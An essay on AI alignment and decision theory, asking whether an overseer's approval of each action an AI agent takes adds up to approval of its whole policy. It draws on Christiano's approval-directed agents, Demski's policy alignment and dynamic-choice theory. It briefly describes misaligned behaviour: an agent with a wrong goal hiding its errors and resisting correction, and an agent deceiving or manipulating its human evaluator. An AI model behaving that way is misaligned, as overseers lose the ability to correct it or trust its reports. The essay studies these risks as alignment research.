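# Whether Locally Endorsed Actions Add Up to a Globally Endorsed Policy

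## Two ways for an agent to follow an overseer's judgment

Someone who acts for a client, such as a broker, can defer to the client's judgment in two ways. One is to choose the option the client would rate highest at each decision. The other is to choose the plan the client would rank highest among complete plans, which cover every situation that might come up. The two methods often lead to the same conduct, but in some cases the client would approve of every step and not of the sequence as a whole. Economists and philosophers have worked on such cases for decades in the theory of dynamic choice, which studies how choices at different times combine.

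The same question comes up for artificial agents. Some proposals for safe AI have a system take whatever action a human supervisor would rate highest at that moment. Others have the supervisor judge the system's behaviour as a whole. Whether the two approaches lead to the same behaviour depends partly on the supervisor's preferences and partly on how the decisions affect one another.

### Terms

The overseer is the person, group or system whose judgment the agent should follow. A context is a situation in which the agent must choose, described by what the agent knows at that point. An action is one of the options the agent has in that context. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every context the agent might meet. For example, "Take an umbrella if rain is forecast, otherwise leave it at home" is a policy with two contexts.

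An overseer locally endorses an action in a given context if the overseer, considering that context alone, rates the action at least as high as any alternative. An overseer globally endorses a policy if the overseer ranks it at least as high as any other available policy. There are usually far more policies than actions. With ten contexts and two actions in each, an overseer has 20 actions to rate but 2¹⁰, or 1,024, policies to rank.

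Ratings and rankings both rest on preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring one option to another as judging it more desirable or more worthy of choice. Theorists usually also require preferences to be complete, meaning that the agent can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. When both conditions hold over a finite set of options, we can order the options and give each a number, called its utility, so that better options get higher numbers.

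Those numbers only rank the options. To compare gambles, one also has to know how strongly an agent prefers one option to another, which Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, measured using lotteries. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and we assign Cardiff a utility of 1 and Amsterdam a utility of 0. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. This is the lottery's expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. In orthodox decision theory, a rational agent prefers the option with the greatest expected utility.

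A decision tree is a diagram of choices and chance events in the order they occur, with an outcome at the end of every branch. It helps when one choice leads to another.

### Christiano's approval-directed agent

In 2014, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), proposed an agent of the step-by-step kind. His essay survives on the website Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. Christiano calls the agent Arthur and the overseer Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

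Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, turned this into a formal model. The overseer scores the agent's action, and the agent chooses its action to maximize that score rather than to bring about a particular state of the world. Oesterheld's overseer may also observe what happens in the world. Christiano's conception is narrower, and Oesterheld cites a comment in which Christiano treats it as crucial that the overseer observes only the action and not its consequences.

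Most of Hugh's ratings are hypothetical, so he can "think" about each decision for longer than would be practical in life, with computers and assistants to help him. He can also rate very small decisions. If Arthur plays chess, Hugh might rate Arthur's choices about which lines of play to explore, and those choices would determine the final move. With billions of small decisions a second, and long hypothetical thought behind each, the whole system could be much smarter than Hugh. The quality of any single decision is still limited, because Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them. If Hugh rates the chess moves themselves, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, and some of those will be bad.

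The size of the ratings matters as well as their order, because Arthur is often unsure how Hugh would rate an action. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across, which is a poor response to a 1% chance of disaster. Christiano suggested that Hugh reserve high ratings for actions that are best given what Arthur knows, and that the ratings reflect how good or bad the outcomes are. If Hugh rates a safe crossing at 0, a needless detour at −1 and a collapse at −1,000, crossing has an expected rating of −10 and the detour has one of −0.99, so Arthur takes the detour.

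Christiano preferred this to an agent with a goal mainly because he worried that mistakes in a goal would last. An agent with the wrong goal might never correct it, and an agent with bad starting beliefs or a bad decision theory might never correct those either. The designers of an approval-directed agent have to decide very little in advance, because when something unforeseen happens, Arthur does what Hugh would most approve of at that point. Arthur can even change how he reasons, or who oversees him, if Hugh would approve of the change.

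Christiano also expected this kind of agent to "fail gracefully". If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions only superficially, Arthur does sloppy work, and people would soon notice unless Hugh had approved of covering it up. A goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the error and resist correction. Christiano argued similarly in Arbital's *Act based agents* that an agent needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that its user would not approve of being killed.

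Critics replied that goals are easier to learn than approval, since there is plenty of evidence about what people want but rather little about how they would rate a machine's decisions. Christiano answered in Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?* that the two are complements. An approval-directed agent can infer what its overseer wants from the overseer's behaviour, use that to predict ratings, and depart from the inferred goal wherever it expects the overseer to object. This seems right to me, but the agent is still limited by the overseer's judgment.

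Christiano hoped to raise that limit by letting Hugh judge with the help of other approval-directed agents, so that together they could assess what Hugh could not assess alone.

Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, doubts the training methods that Christiano later built on the proposal but thinks its basic intuition may be worth saving. An agent that maximizes the output of a human's evaluation has a reason to deceive or manipulate the human. But if the human's present self evaluates the plan, "brainwash the human" scores badly and the agent drops it. Byrnes takes this reading, and two problems with it, from Abram Demski. First, no human could inspect the billions of plans a capable system would consider, so a learned imitation has to stand in for the human, and it may judge plans differently. Second, a human cannot judge a plan that relies on physics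 he has never heard of. Byrnes offers no solution to either problem.

### The coherence claim

Arthur has to predict Hugh's ratings. If he runs a calculation because it will help him predict well, he still has an internal goal. Christiano's answer was to apply the same procedure to these calculations, so that Arthur runs one because Hugh would rate running it highly. According to the Arbital essay, as long as Hugh is coherent, he will also approve of Arthur's conduct as a whole if Arthur always picks steps with high ratings. Christiano compared this to maximizing some quantity X, where steps that each maximize X lead to behaviour that maximizes X.

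He made the claim about Arthur's internal steps, but it doesn't depend on the steps being internal. An approval-directed agent needs the claim to hold just as much for its actions in the world, because Hugh rates Arthur's actions one at a time but is affected by all of them together.

Christiano's claim depends on the word "coherent", which he did not define. Transitive preferences are surely part of it. Suppose Hugh finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. He would accept a swap of A for B, then of B for C, and would then pay a small sum to swap C for A. He ends up with A again and less money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as the money pump argument for transitivity. It also shows why Christiano needed the coherence condition, because an agent that followed Hugh's judgment one trade at a time would lead him into a loss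 that he rejects.

Transitivity may not be enough, however. The comparison with maximizing X is less simple than it looks because, as Oesterheld notes in a footnote, one usually cannot evaluate a single action without knowing how the agent will handle the situations that result. Even when one can, he adds, the best policy from an earlier standpoint sometimes prescribes different actions from those that look best individually.

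Christiano concedes in his essay that an agent built out of approval-directed parts, all under Hugh's oversight, is not the same as an approval-directed agent under Hugh's oversight, because the assembled agent may make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand. He considered this an advantage, and it may well be one. But it means that Hugh can approve of every part without understanding the whole agent well enough to approve of it.

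### Demski's policy alignment

Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, started from the human's view of the machine's behaviour. Demski (2018), in *Policy Alignment*, imagined a robot that helps a perfectly rational human, and wrote down what the human would like the robot to do when it has evidence e:

R(e) = argmaxₐ Σₛ P(s | R(e) = a) × U(s)

Here R(e) is the robot's response to evidence e, a is an action it could take, and s ranges over complete states of the world. P and U are the human's probability and utility functions. For each action a, the formula gives the human's expected utility supposing that the statement "the robot does a on seeing e" is true. Argmax picks the action with the highest expected utility. Because a robot has no direct access to P and U, it has to approximate this choice, and Demski called any attempt to do so "policy alignment".

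Both functions belong to the human. In value learning, by contrast, a machine learns what people want but pursues it using its own beliefs. Suppose a machine is convinced that a plan would do great good, its human is convinced that the plan would do great harm, and there is no time to find out who is right. A value learner would carry out the plan, whereas a machine with policy alignment would hold back, provided it had estimated the human's view correctly. A serious objection to policy alignment is that human beliefs may not be good enough to guide the machine's actions.

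Another of Demski's reasons for keeping beliefs and preferences together is that behaviour alone cannot separate them. Someone who ignores all evidence that love is not real might think a loveless world extremely improbable, or might not care what happens in one. Either would lead to the same choices. To optimize U on its own, a machine would have to tell these explanations apart, but it does not need to if it uses the formula above.

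In Christiano's proposal, Hugh understands Arthur's situation and rates the actions available there. In Demski's formula, the human supposes only that the robot would respond to e in a certain way, not that e has happened, so the sum includes worlds where e never occurs. This changes the choice only if the robot's response to e affects those other worlds, as it can when somebody predicts the robot and acts on the prediction.

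Demski himself warned against confusing the two proposals. He first used the name "policy approval" but dropped it, partly because it sounded too much like "approval-directed agent", which he said "means something different". He saw similarities between the two, but not enough to justify a shared word.

Despite its name, Demski's formula selects one response at a time. The idea can be extended to ranking complete policies, as the later version of updateless decision theory already does. Under this theory, due to Wei Dai, an agent acts as it would have wanted to commit itself to acting before it made its observations. *UDT1.01* recounts that the first version selects the best action for the current situation, judged from that earlier standpoint. The later version selects a whole policy at the start and then follows it. Wei Dai explains in the discussion there that he had assumed choosing the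 best local action would produce the best overall strategy, until he found an apparent counterexample. Christiano makes a similar assumption about Hugh in another setting.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the later procedure exactly. The agent computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and finds the best mapping, f\*. On receiving input X, it returns f\*(X). With the overseer's probabilities and utilities in place of the agent's, and π for a policy, this becomes:

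π\* = argmax over π of Σₛ P(s | π) × U(s)

For an overseer who ranks policies by expected utility, π\* is a globally endorsed policy.

### A case in which the methods agree

Suppose an agent can invest an overseer's money in a venture that is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Investing yields 10 if the venture is sound and −8 if it is not, and declining yields 0. Before deciding, the agent can pay 1 for a test that reveals whether the venture is sound. The overseer cares only about the expected total.

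If we ignore differences that concern only situations the agent never reaches, there are six policies.

| Policy | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the test and invest | ½ × 10 + ½ × (−8) | 1 |
| Skip the test and decline | 0 | 0 |
| Test, then invest whatever the news | −1 + ½ × 10 + ½ × (−8) | 0 |
| Test, then invest only on good news | −1 + ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 | 4 |
| Test, then invest only on bad news | −1 + ½ × 0 + ½ × (−8) | −5 |
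| Test, then decline whatever the news | −1 + 0 | −1 |

An overseer who compares whole policies picks the fourth, worth 4.

Now suppose the agent goes context by context, working from the last choices in the decision tree to the first, a method called backward induction. After good news, investing brings 10 and declining brings 0, so the overseer rates investing higher. After bad news, investing brings −8 and declining brings 0, so the overseer rates declining higher. The price of the test doesn't affect either comparison, because the agent has already paid it. Without a test, investing is worth 1 on average, which beats 0. At the first choice, testing is worth 4 on average (10 or 0 with equal chance, minus the price of 1), while skipping the test is worth 1. The overseer therefore rates testing higher, and the agent ends up with the same policy as before.

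Demski's formula gives the same answer. Suppose the human expects the robot to buy the test and to invest on good news. The human's expected utility is then 0 if the robot would also invest on bad news, and 4 if it would decline. The overseer who had already heard the bad news saw a gap of 8 between these actions. The gap here is half that because bad news has only an even chance of arriving, but declining is still better.

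The agreement depended on how the overseer rated the first step. Rating the test at 4 assumes that the agent will use the news well. An overseer who expected the agent to invest regardless would rate the test at 0, rate skipping it higher, and end up with 1 instead of 4. The example also makes agreement easier by assuming that the overseer values a loss of 8 the same way before and after the bad news, and that nobody alters the odds by guessing what the agent would do. These assumptions can fail in practice, because real overseers change their minds and real agents have onlookers. The remaining questions are when the two methods agree and what goes wrong with each when they do not.

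## Conditions under which step-by-step choice and whole-plan choice agree

A chooser can solve a decision tree in two ways. In the normal form, the chooser ranks every complete plan at the start and picks one. In the extensive form, the chooser makes each choice only on reaching it. An overseer who ranks whole policies uses the normal form, and one who rates actions context by context uses the extensive form. Economists and philosophers have mostly compared the two for a single person planning their own future, but much of what they found also applies to an overseer and an agent.

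*Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) uses the example of a walk in the Lake District. It may rain tomorrow, and the walker can take a waterproof or leave it at home. Taking it is worth 10 if it rains and 15 if it stays dry, while leaving it is worth 5 if it rains and 20 if it stays dry. The walker can also buy a newspaper first for the forecast, which lowers each of these values by 1.

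Huntley and Troffaes give no probabilities, so suppose the newspaper is equally likely to forecast rain or dry weather. Rain follows a forecast of rain 80% of the time and a dry forecast 10% of the time, so the overall chance of rain is 45%. In the normal form, the walker compares six plans. The best plan, worth 13.75, is to buy the newspaper and take the waterproof only if rain is forecast. The second best, worth 13.25, is to skip the newspaper and leave the waterproof at home.

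### Backward induction

Backward induction, which solved the investment example earlier, finds the same plan without listing all six. In full, it goes as follows.

1. Start with the last choices. After a forecast of rain, taking the waterproof is worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 14 = 10, and leaving it is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 19 = 7, so the walker takes it. After a dry forecast, taking it is worth 13.5 and leaving it is worth 17.5, so the walker leaves it. With no newspaper, the figures are 12.75 and 13.25, and the walker again leaves it.
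2. Replace each of these choices with the value of its best option: 10, 17.5 and 13.25.
3. Average over the chance event that comes before. The two forecasts are equally likely, so buying the newspaper is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 17.5 = 13.75.
4. Move back to the first choice and compare. Buying the newspaper (13.75) beats skipping it (13.25).

In a longer tree, steps 2 to 4 repeat until the calculation reaches the start. This can take far less calculation than comparing whole plans, because the number of plans grows much faster than the number of actions.

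The continuation is the behaviour assumed to follow an action when that action is rated. In backward induction, it is always the best behaviour available after that action.

### Why the two forms agree under expected utility

Suppose an overseer ranks plans by expected utility, and the tree has finitely many choices and chance events. V(π, n) is the expected utility of following plan π from point n onward. At an endpoint, V is the utility of the outcome. At a chance event, V is the average value of the branches, weighted by their probabilities given everything that has happened so far. At a choice, V is the value of the branch that π selects.

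Now pick any point n, and let q be the probability that an agent following π gets there. The value of the whole plan splits into two parts:

V(π, start) = q × V(π, n) + the contribution of every path that misses n

Suppose another plan does better than π from n onward by an amount d. Switching to that plan at n raises the value of the whole plan by q × d, where q is the probability of reaching n. If q is greater than zero, a plan that is best overall must also be best from n onward, because otherwise such a switch would improve it. For example, taking the waterproof after a forecast of rain beats leaving it by 3, and the walker gets that forecast half the time. A walker who buys the newspaper but leaves the waterproof at home whatever the forecast would therefore gain 1.5 by taking it when the forecast is for rain, raising the plan's value from 12.25 to 13.75.

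This shows that the best plan consists of good steps. The converse, that good steps make a best plan, can be shown by working backward from the endpoints. Suppose backward induction has produced a plan π\* that no other plan beats from any point directly after n. If n is a chance event, V(π\*, n) is a weighted average of values that no plan can beat, and the weights are the same for every plan, so no plan beats π\* at n. If n is a choice, π\* takes the branch with the highest value. Any other plan takes either the same branch, where it can do no better, or a branch worth no more, so again no plan beats π\* at n. The same argument applies to each earlier point, back to the start.

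Each assumption about the overseer does a particular job in this proof.

Under expected utility, a plan's value is the sum of two terms, one for the branch at node n and one for everything else.

Updating by conditioning means keeping the relative odds of the remaining possibilities after learning something, which makes the overseer's weights at n match those in the original plan. Suppose instead that the overseer starts the morning expecting rain after 80% of rain forecasts, but on reading such a forecast puts the chance at 30%. Leaving the waterproof is then worth 14.5 and taking it only 12.5, so the overseer rejects the plan that looked best that morning.

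Fixed tastes ensure that an outcome has the same utility when the overseer judges it at n as it had at the start.

An agent with perfect memory can change what it does at decision point n without changing what it does anywhere else. An agent that cannot tell n from another point has to do the same thing at both, so a change that improves the result at one may worsen it at the other.

The splicing step also assumes that what the agent would do at n does not affect the value of paths that miss n. Huntley and Troffaes call this act-state independence and do not cover cases where it fails. It fails if, for example, someone forecasts the agent's behaviour at n and acts on the forecast.

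Finally, the tree has to be finite, so that there are last choices to start from and a best option at each one.

Siniscalchi (2011) describes the same result in terms of dynamic consistency. If risk preferences stay the same and beliefs follow Bayes' rule, the plan that a decision maker judges best at one point is still best at later ones. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, considers a myopic chooser who picks their favourite of the remaining plans at every point, ignoring what came before. If this chooser maximizes expected utility, each plan they pick is part of the original best plan, so they don't need to remember having made one.

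### Branches with probability zero

When q is zero, half of the proof fails. The gain from fixing a bad instruction is 0 × d, so the best overall plan can prescribe anything at a point it never reaches. Suppose the newspaper costs 2 instead of 1, so that skipping it is best. An overseer who ranks whole plans then has no preference about what the walker does with a forecast of rain. If the walker ends up with a newspaper by mistake, the chosen plan may well have him leave the waterproof at home.

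Backward induction settles such a case because it solves every choice in the tree, including those that the agent's own earlier choices rule out. It helps less when the overseer has assigned a chance event probability zero. Conditioning on such an event means dividing by zero, so the overseer has no updated beliefs for rating the actions. Theorists usually keep these events out of the tree. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, prunes every branch with probability zero, and Huntley and Troffaes attach the same restriction to their remarks on expected utility.

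Pruning branches that seem impossible is less safe for a real overseer. An overseer who assigns zero probability to a sensor failing has no reason to prefer one policy to another based on what the agent does when the sensor fails, but that may be when the agent most needs guidance.

### Independence

The splitting step in the proof depends on independence, which means that a part shared by two gambles does not affect how you rank them. If you prefer A to B, you must also prefer "A with probability p, otherwise Q" to "B with probability p, otherwise Q", for any third prize Q and any positive p.

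Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, recounts an illustration by Howard Raiffa. You draw one ball from an urn that holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If it is orange, you get Q. If it is white, you choose between A and B. At 8.55 you must announce what you would choose after a white ball, at 9.00 you draw a white ball, and at 9.05 you make the choice. Raiffa asked whether your choice at 9.05 should depend on what Q was, and whether your announcement at 8.55 should differ from that choice. If the answer to both is no, your preferences satisfy independence in this case.

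An expected-utility maximizer's choice between the two gambles never depends on Q. The gambles are worth p × u(A) + (1 − p) × u(Q) and p × u(B) + (1 − p) × u(Q), and the Q term is the same in both. Many people do let Q affect their choice, most famously in problems that the economist Maurice Allais devised.

### McClennen's conditions

Raiffa's two questions combine several ideas, which the philosopher Edward McClennen separated in 1990. Lotito states McClennen's conditions both in words and formally. In each condition, an acceptable plan is one the chooser would be willing to adopt.

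- Simple reduction: when a single choice at the start settles everything, the chooser ranks plans only by their possible outcomes and the probabilities of those outcomes.
- Agreement of normal and extensive form: the chooser accepts the same plans whether one choice at the start commits to the whole plan or each step remains to be taken in turn.
- Dynamic consistency: at any point that an acceptable plan reaches, the chooser accepts exactly those continuations that belong to plans acceptable at the start.
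- Separability: at any point in a tree, the chooser accepts the same continuations as if the rest of the tree were a new problem with no past.

Dynamic consistency and separability are easily confused, but neither implies the other. Dynamic consistency requires a person to evaluate a later choice the same way at the start as when they reach it. Separability requires them to evaluate the choice when they reach it as they would if no earlier choices had led up to it. For example, someone who sticks to a plan because it was the plan may be dynamically consistent but violate separability.

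An overseer who rates an action in one context, without considering how things might have gone otherwise, is answering the out-of-the-blue question. Deriving a ranking of whole policies from that answer requires all four conditions.

Together, they force independence. Consider Raiffa's urn again.

1. At the start there are two plans, "A if white" and "B if white". By simple reduction and the agreement of the two forms, the overseer ranks them as the gambles "A with probability p, otherwise Q" and "B with probability p, otherwise Q".
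2. By dynamic consistency, the overseer accepts A after a white ball exactly when "A if white" was acceptable at the start.
3. By separability, the overseer accepts A after a white ball exactly when A would be acceptable in a simple choice between A and B.

The ranking of the two gambles therefore matches the ranking of A and B, whatever Q is.

The conditions also require the overseer to have an ordering of the options. Suppose an overseer strictly prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Offered all three at once, the overseer must accept at least one, say X. If the overseer instead first takes Y or moves on, and then chooses between X and Z, the available outcomes are the same. So by reduction and the agreement of the two forms, moving on to get X is an acceptable plan. By dynamic consistency, X is still acceptable at the second step, and by separability, it is acceptable in a simple choice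 between X and Z. But the overseer strictly prefers Z to X, so X can't be acceptable. The same argument rules out Y, by pairing it with X at the second step, and Z, by pairing it with Y. No option is left to accept, so the conditions exclude cyclic preferences. They also exclude incomplete preferences, as an example from Huntley and Troffaes will show.

### Hammond's argument

The economist Peter Hammond had already reached much the same conclusion from a different starting point. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988) starts with behaviour in decision trees, without assuming that the chooser has preferences. Hammond then works out what that behaviour must look like if it meets certain conditions. He later restated the argument for ethics, to explain why anyone should think there is a "social preference ordering".

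He begins with a behaviour norm, a rule that specifies which action or actions are acceptable at each choice in every tree. He then makes three assumptions.

The domain is unrestricted, so the norm has to cover every logically possible finite tree whose endpoints carry consequences of the relevant kind.

Behaviour is consistent in subtrees, meaning that the norm recommends the same actions at a point whether the subtree starting there is part of a larger tree or the whole problem.

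The norm is consequentialist, meaning that only consequences matter. If two decision trees offer the same range of consequences with the same probabilities, behaviour in both must lead to the same consequences.

Hammond's proof compares decision trees. In Raiffa's urn, the choice between A and B comes after the draw. Another tree offers the same two gambles but puts the choice before the draw. Consequentialism requires the same behaviour in both trees, and consistency requires the choice after a white ball to match a simple choice between A and B. Together, these requirements imply independence. Similar comparisons yield a complete and transitive ordering. The unrestricted domain ensures that every tree the proof needs is available.

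To get expected utility, he adds a fourth assumption, continuity, under which behaviour does not jump when probabilities change slightly. An overseer who would accept no gain in exchange for even the tiniest risk of a death violates continuity. But such an overseer can still have a complete ordering that satisfies independence, for example by judging plans first by the probability of a death and then, among ties, by expected gain. Both quantities are weighted sums over branches, so the splicing argument still works. The agreement between step-by-step and whole-plan choice depends more on ordering and independence than on a single utility scale.

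Hammond works with decision trees because real decisions usually leave room to change one's mind. The normal form hides this by treating a plan as one irrevocable choice. He warns that people who don't maximize expected utility risk making plans they later revise, even when nothing unforeseen happens.

He also anticipates the complaint that an ordering is too crude to capture ethics, and replies that an ordering can range over an immensely complicated set of consequences. Ernst Zermelo showed that each player in chess has an optimal strategy, but nobody could hope to find it. Similarly, there may be a policy that an overseer would rank highest even if neither the overseer nor the agent can work out what it is.

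### The objection that Hammond assumes separability

Critics reply that Hammond has assumed the point in dispute. If behaviour in a subtree must match behaviour when that subtree is the whole problem, then what might have happened earlier can't matter, which is separability. The economist Mark Machina calls this assumption "consequentialism", and Lotito's *Resolute Choice in interaction* treats it as equivalent to McClennen's separability. Someone who thinks a risk already run can bear on what to do now will reject Hammond's consistency assumption, and the theorem gives them no reason to accept it.

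According to Lotito, McClennen counts a principle as a requirement of rationality only if people who violate it achieve their own ends less well. A resolute chooser, who keeps to the original plan despite now preferring something else, violates separability but achieves their ends no less well. On this view, rationality would require neither separability nor independence.

Etchart-Vincent restates a theorem from Hammond's work. Suppose a chooser has a complete, transitive and continuous ranking, treats a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to the single lottery with the same overall odds, and cares only about what can still happen. Then dynamic consistency holds if and only if independence does. Hammond used this connection to defend independence. But a chooser who violates independence can also restore dynamic consistency by giving up one of the other assumptions, and Etchart-Vincent thinks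 it fair to do so.

Hammond usually answers counterexamples by describing the consequences more fully. Bradley and Stefánsson note in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that preferences for fairness raise the same difficulties as attitudes to risk. Suppose an overseer wants to toss a fair coin to decide which of two equally sick patients gets the last dose of a medicine. Once the coin has landed, separability seems to imply that the overseer should toss it again, since the patients are the same and the overseer wanted to toss the coin before. Hammond could say that giving the dose to the patient who won a fair toss is a different consequence from simply giving it to that patient, so the overseer faces a new problem after the toss.

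This works, but once the history is part of the consequence, separability rules out much less, because almost any sensitivity to the past can count as sensitivity to a consequence. Including the history also conflicts with the unrestricted domain. "Won a fair toss" can't be the endpoint of a tree that contains no toss, so Hammond can no longer draw every tree his proof needs.

I think the objection is a good one against the claim that everyone ought to maximize expected utility. It is much weaker when these results are applied to an overseer and an agent, because the overseer has no duty to satisfy separability. We only need to check whether it holds, to learn whether a particular overseer's ratings combine into a policy that the overseer would choose. A designer who asks about each context in isolation will get answers that ignore what might have happened instead, even if the overseer takes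 this into account when ranking policies.

### Subtree perfectness

Hammond and McClennen show what agreement requires when there are probabilities. Huntley and Troffaes drop both probabilities and utilities, and assume only a choice function, written opt. Given a set of options and an event that has occurred, opt returns the options the chooser finds acceptable, of which there must be at least one. Each option is a gamble, meaning that it yields some reward in every possible state of the world.

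They ask when a choice function is "subtree perfect". Suppose someone can take scones now or wait, and after waiting can have cake or ice cream. Looking at the whole tree, he plans to wait and have ice cream. If he would also pick ice cream when offered only cake or ice cream, his solution is subtree perfect. If he would pick cake, or be happy with either, it is not. In general, the requirement is that for every part of the tree that an acceptable plan reaches:

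solution of the whole tree, restricted to the part = solution of the part on its own

They prove that whole-plan choice satisfies this requirement in every tree if and only if the choice function meets three conditions, called conditioning, intersection and mixture.

**Conditioning** requires that if two gambles pay the same in every state that is still possible, the chooser accepts both or neither. Suppose you roll a die and learn only whether the result is even or odd. If it is odd, you get nothing. If it is even, you choose between a bet that pays 10 on a 1 or a 2 and a bet that pays 10 on a 2, a 3 or a 5. Given an even roll, each bet pays only on a 2. Someone who accepts just the bet with more winning numbers violates conditioning. The two complete plans pay the same on every roll, so both are acceptable from the start, yet at the later choice this person accepts only one. Huntley and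 Troffaes regard the condition as more a technical detail than an important point.

**Intersection.** If a shorter menu drawn from a longer one includes at least one of the longer menu's acceptable options, then the acceptable options on the shorter menu are exactly the ones it shares with the longer menu's acceptable options. In symbols, if 𝒴 is a subset of 𝒳 and opt(𝒳 | A) has a member in 𝒴, then opt(𝒴 | A) = opt(𝒳 | A) ∩ 𝒴.

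Huntley and Troffaes show how step-by-step choice and whole-plan choice can disagree for a chooser who rejects an option only when another is better in every state. To put numbers on their example, let X pay 2 and Z pay 3, rain or shine, and let Y pay 5 in rain and 0 in shine. The chooser first takes Z or moves on, and after moving on picks X or Y. Over the whole tree, Z rules out X, so the acceptable plans are to take Z or to move on and pick Y. At the second choice considered alone, however, both X and Y are acceptable, since neither is better in every state. An agent that asks for approval at each step could therefore get the overseer's permission to pass up Z and then to pick X, and end up with less than Z would have paid, rain or shine. The intersection condition is equivalent to having a complete and transitive ranking, so it is the same as Hammond's ordering.

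The **mixture** condition applies when the chooser gets a fixed reward if an event A has not happened and picks from a menu if it has. It requires the acceptable plans to be exactly those that pick an acceptable option from the menu once A has happened. This is a version of independence that does not use probabilities.

An overseer who ranks plans by their worst outcome violates this condition. Suppose the agent can choose a reward of 10 or 5 if it rains, and gets 0 if it stays dry. Both plans have a worst outcome of 0, so the overseer ranks them equally and would accept a plan that takes 5 in rain. Once it has rained, the same overseer accepts only the 10. Here the step-by-step ratings serve the overseer better than the ranking of plans.

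Huntley and Troffaes use two small trees, one that begins with a chance event and one that begins with a choice, to prove that the conditions are necessary. To prove that they are sufficient, they build up from small trees to larger ones, much as in the expected-utility proof above. They also show that if a chooser meets McClennen's conditions, their choice function must satisfy all three conditions above.

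### Backward induction without subtree perfectness

If a choice function is subtree-perfect, backward induction always finds the right plans. The reverse does not hold, which surprised Huntley and Troffaes. Their version of backward induction keeps every plan that is acceptable so far, instead of a single best one, and eliminates more at each step back. In the example with X, Y and Z, it keeps both X and Y at the second choice. At the first choice, it compares them with Z and drops X. That leaves Y and Z, the correct result, even though the choice function fails the intersection condition.

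Backward induction also works for some choosers who cannot settle on one probability distribution, such as a person who accepts any plan that is best under at least one distribution they find plausible. It works even though this person's preferences are incomplete and therefore lack subtree perfectness.

Using backward induction to calculate a plan is different from asking for approval at each step. Whenever the calculation works, every acceptable plan consists of steps that are acceptable on their own, but acceptable steps need not form an acceptable plan. An agent might pick X if it moves on and then asks the overseer about the second choice alone, but it will never do so if it calculates at the start and keeps to the result.

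If a choice function is subtree perfect, its normal and extensive forms are also equivalent. Huntley and Troffaes count the two forms as equivalent when one can cross out actions, choice by choice, so that the plans still possible are exactly the acceptable ones.

Without a choice function of this kind, a list of permitted actions for each context may not capture which policies an overseer accepts. Suppose an agent will hear either good news or bad news and must then send a report to office 1 or office 2. The overseer wants the choice of office to reveal the news, so the agent may use office 1 for good news and office 2 for bad, or the reverse. Either office is therefore acceptable in each context taken alone. But an agent permitted to use either office in both contexts can send every report to office 1, which the overseer rejects. No context-by-context list of permitted actions allows exactly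 the two acceptable policies.

Huntley and Troffaes consider subtree perfectness desirable and advise careful thought before giving it up. They don't claim that the normal form is the best way to solve a tree, since people can change their minds along the way. They add that one could argue the normal form is acceptable only when the chooser won't be able to do so, as when someone instructs others in advance to carry out the actions. An overseer who gives an agent a policy and then leaves it alone is in roughly that position, but one who answers the agent's questions as they arise can still change their mind.

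### What goes wrong without each assumption

| Assumption | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|
| The overseer's preferences are transitive | The agent follows approved swaps in a circle and pays at each turn |
| The overseer can compare any two options | Approved steps lead to an option that is worse in every state than one the agent passed up |
| Independence (the mixture condition) | The overseer approves a plan before a chance event and rejects it afterwards, or accepts a plan that includes a poor choice |
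| Separability | The answer the overseer gives about a context alone differs from what the best policy prescribes there |
| The overseer ranks a plan the same way whether the agent commits to it at once or carries it out in steps | Redrawing the same problem as a different tree changes which plan wins |
| Fixed tastes | The agent starts on a plan that the overseer no longer wants by the time it matters |
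| Beliefs updated by conditioning | The overseer's later odds conflict with the odds behind the plan, so good news or bad news overturns it without reason |
| Perfect memory | The agent can't tell two contexts apart, so improving its behaviour in one changes its behaviour in the other |
| What the agent would do in one context has no effect on other branches | The best action in a context makes the whole policy worse, for instance because someone predicted it |
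| Every branch has positive probability | The best policy may prescribe anything at all on a branch with probability zero |
| Finitely many choices | There is no last choice to work back from, and each step can be an improvement while the whole sequence is a disaster |
| Ratings assume the behaviour that will really follow | The overseer approves a first step that pays off only with a follow-up that never comes, or rejects one that would have gone well |

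## What a score for a single action has to measure

The investment example showed that an overseer can misjudge a first step by being wrong about the second. In a simpler case, an agent can choose Safe, which gives a reward of 5, or Open, which opens a door and gives no reward itself. Behind the door, the agent can choose Left, which gives a reward of 10, or Right, which gives 0. Nobody can say how good Open is without knowing, or assuming, which way the agent will go afterwards.

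A score could measure an action's immediate value, its total value if the agent then acts as the overseer expects, or its total value if the agent then acts as well as possible.

| What the rating measures | Safe | Open | Higher-rated action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit at this step alone | 5 | 0 | Safe |
| Total, if the overseer expects Right | 5 | 0 | Safe |
| Total, if the overseer expects Left | 5 | 10 | Open |
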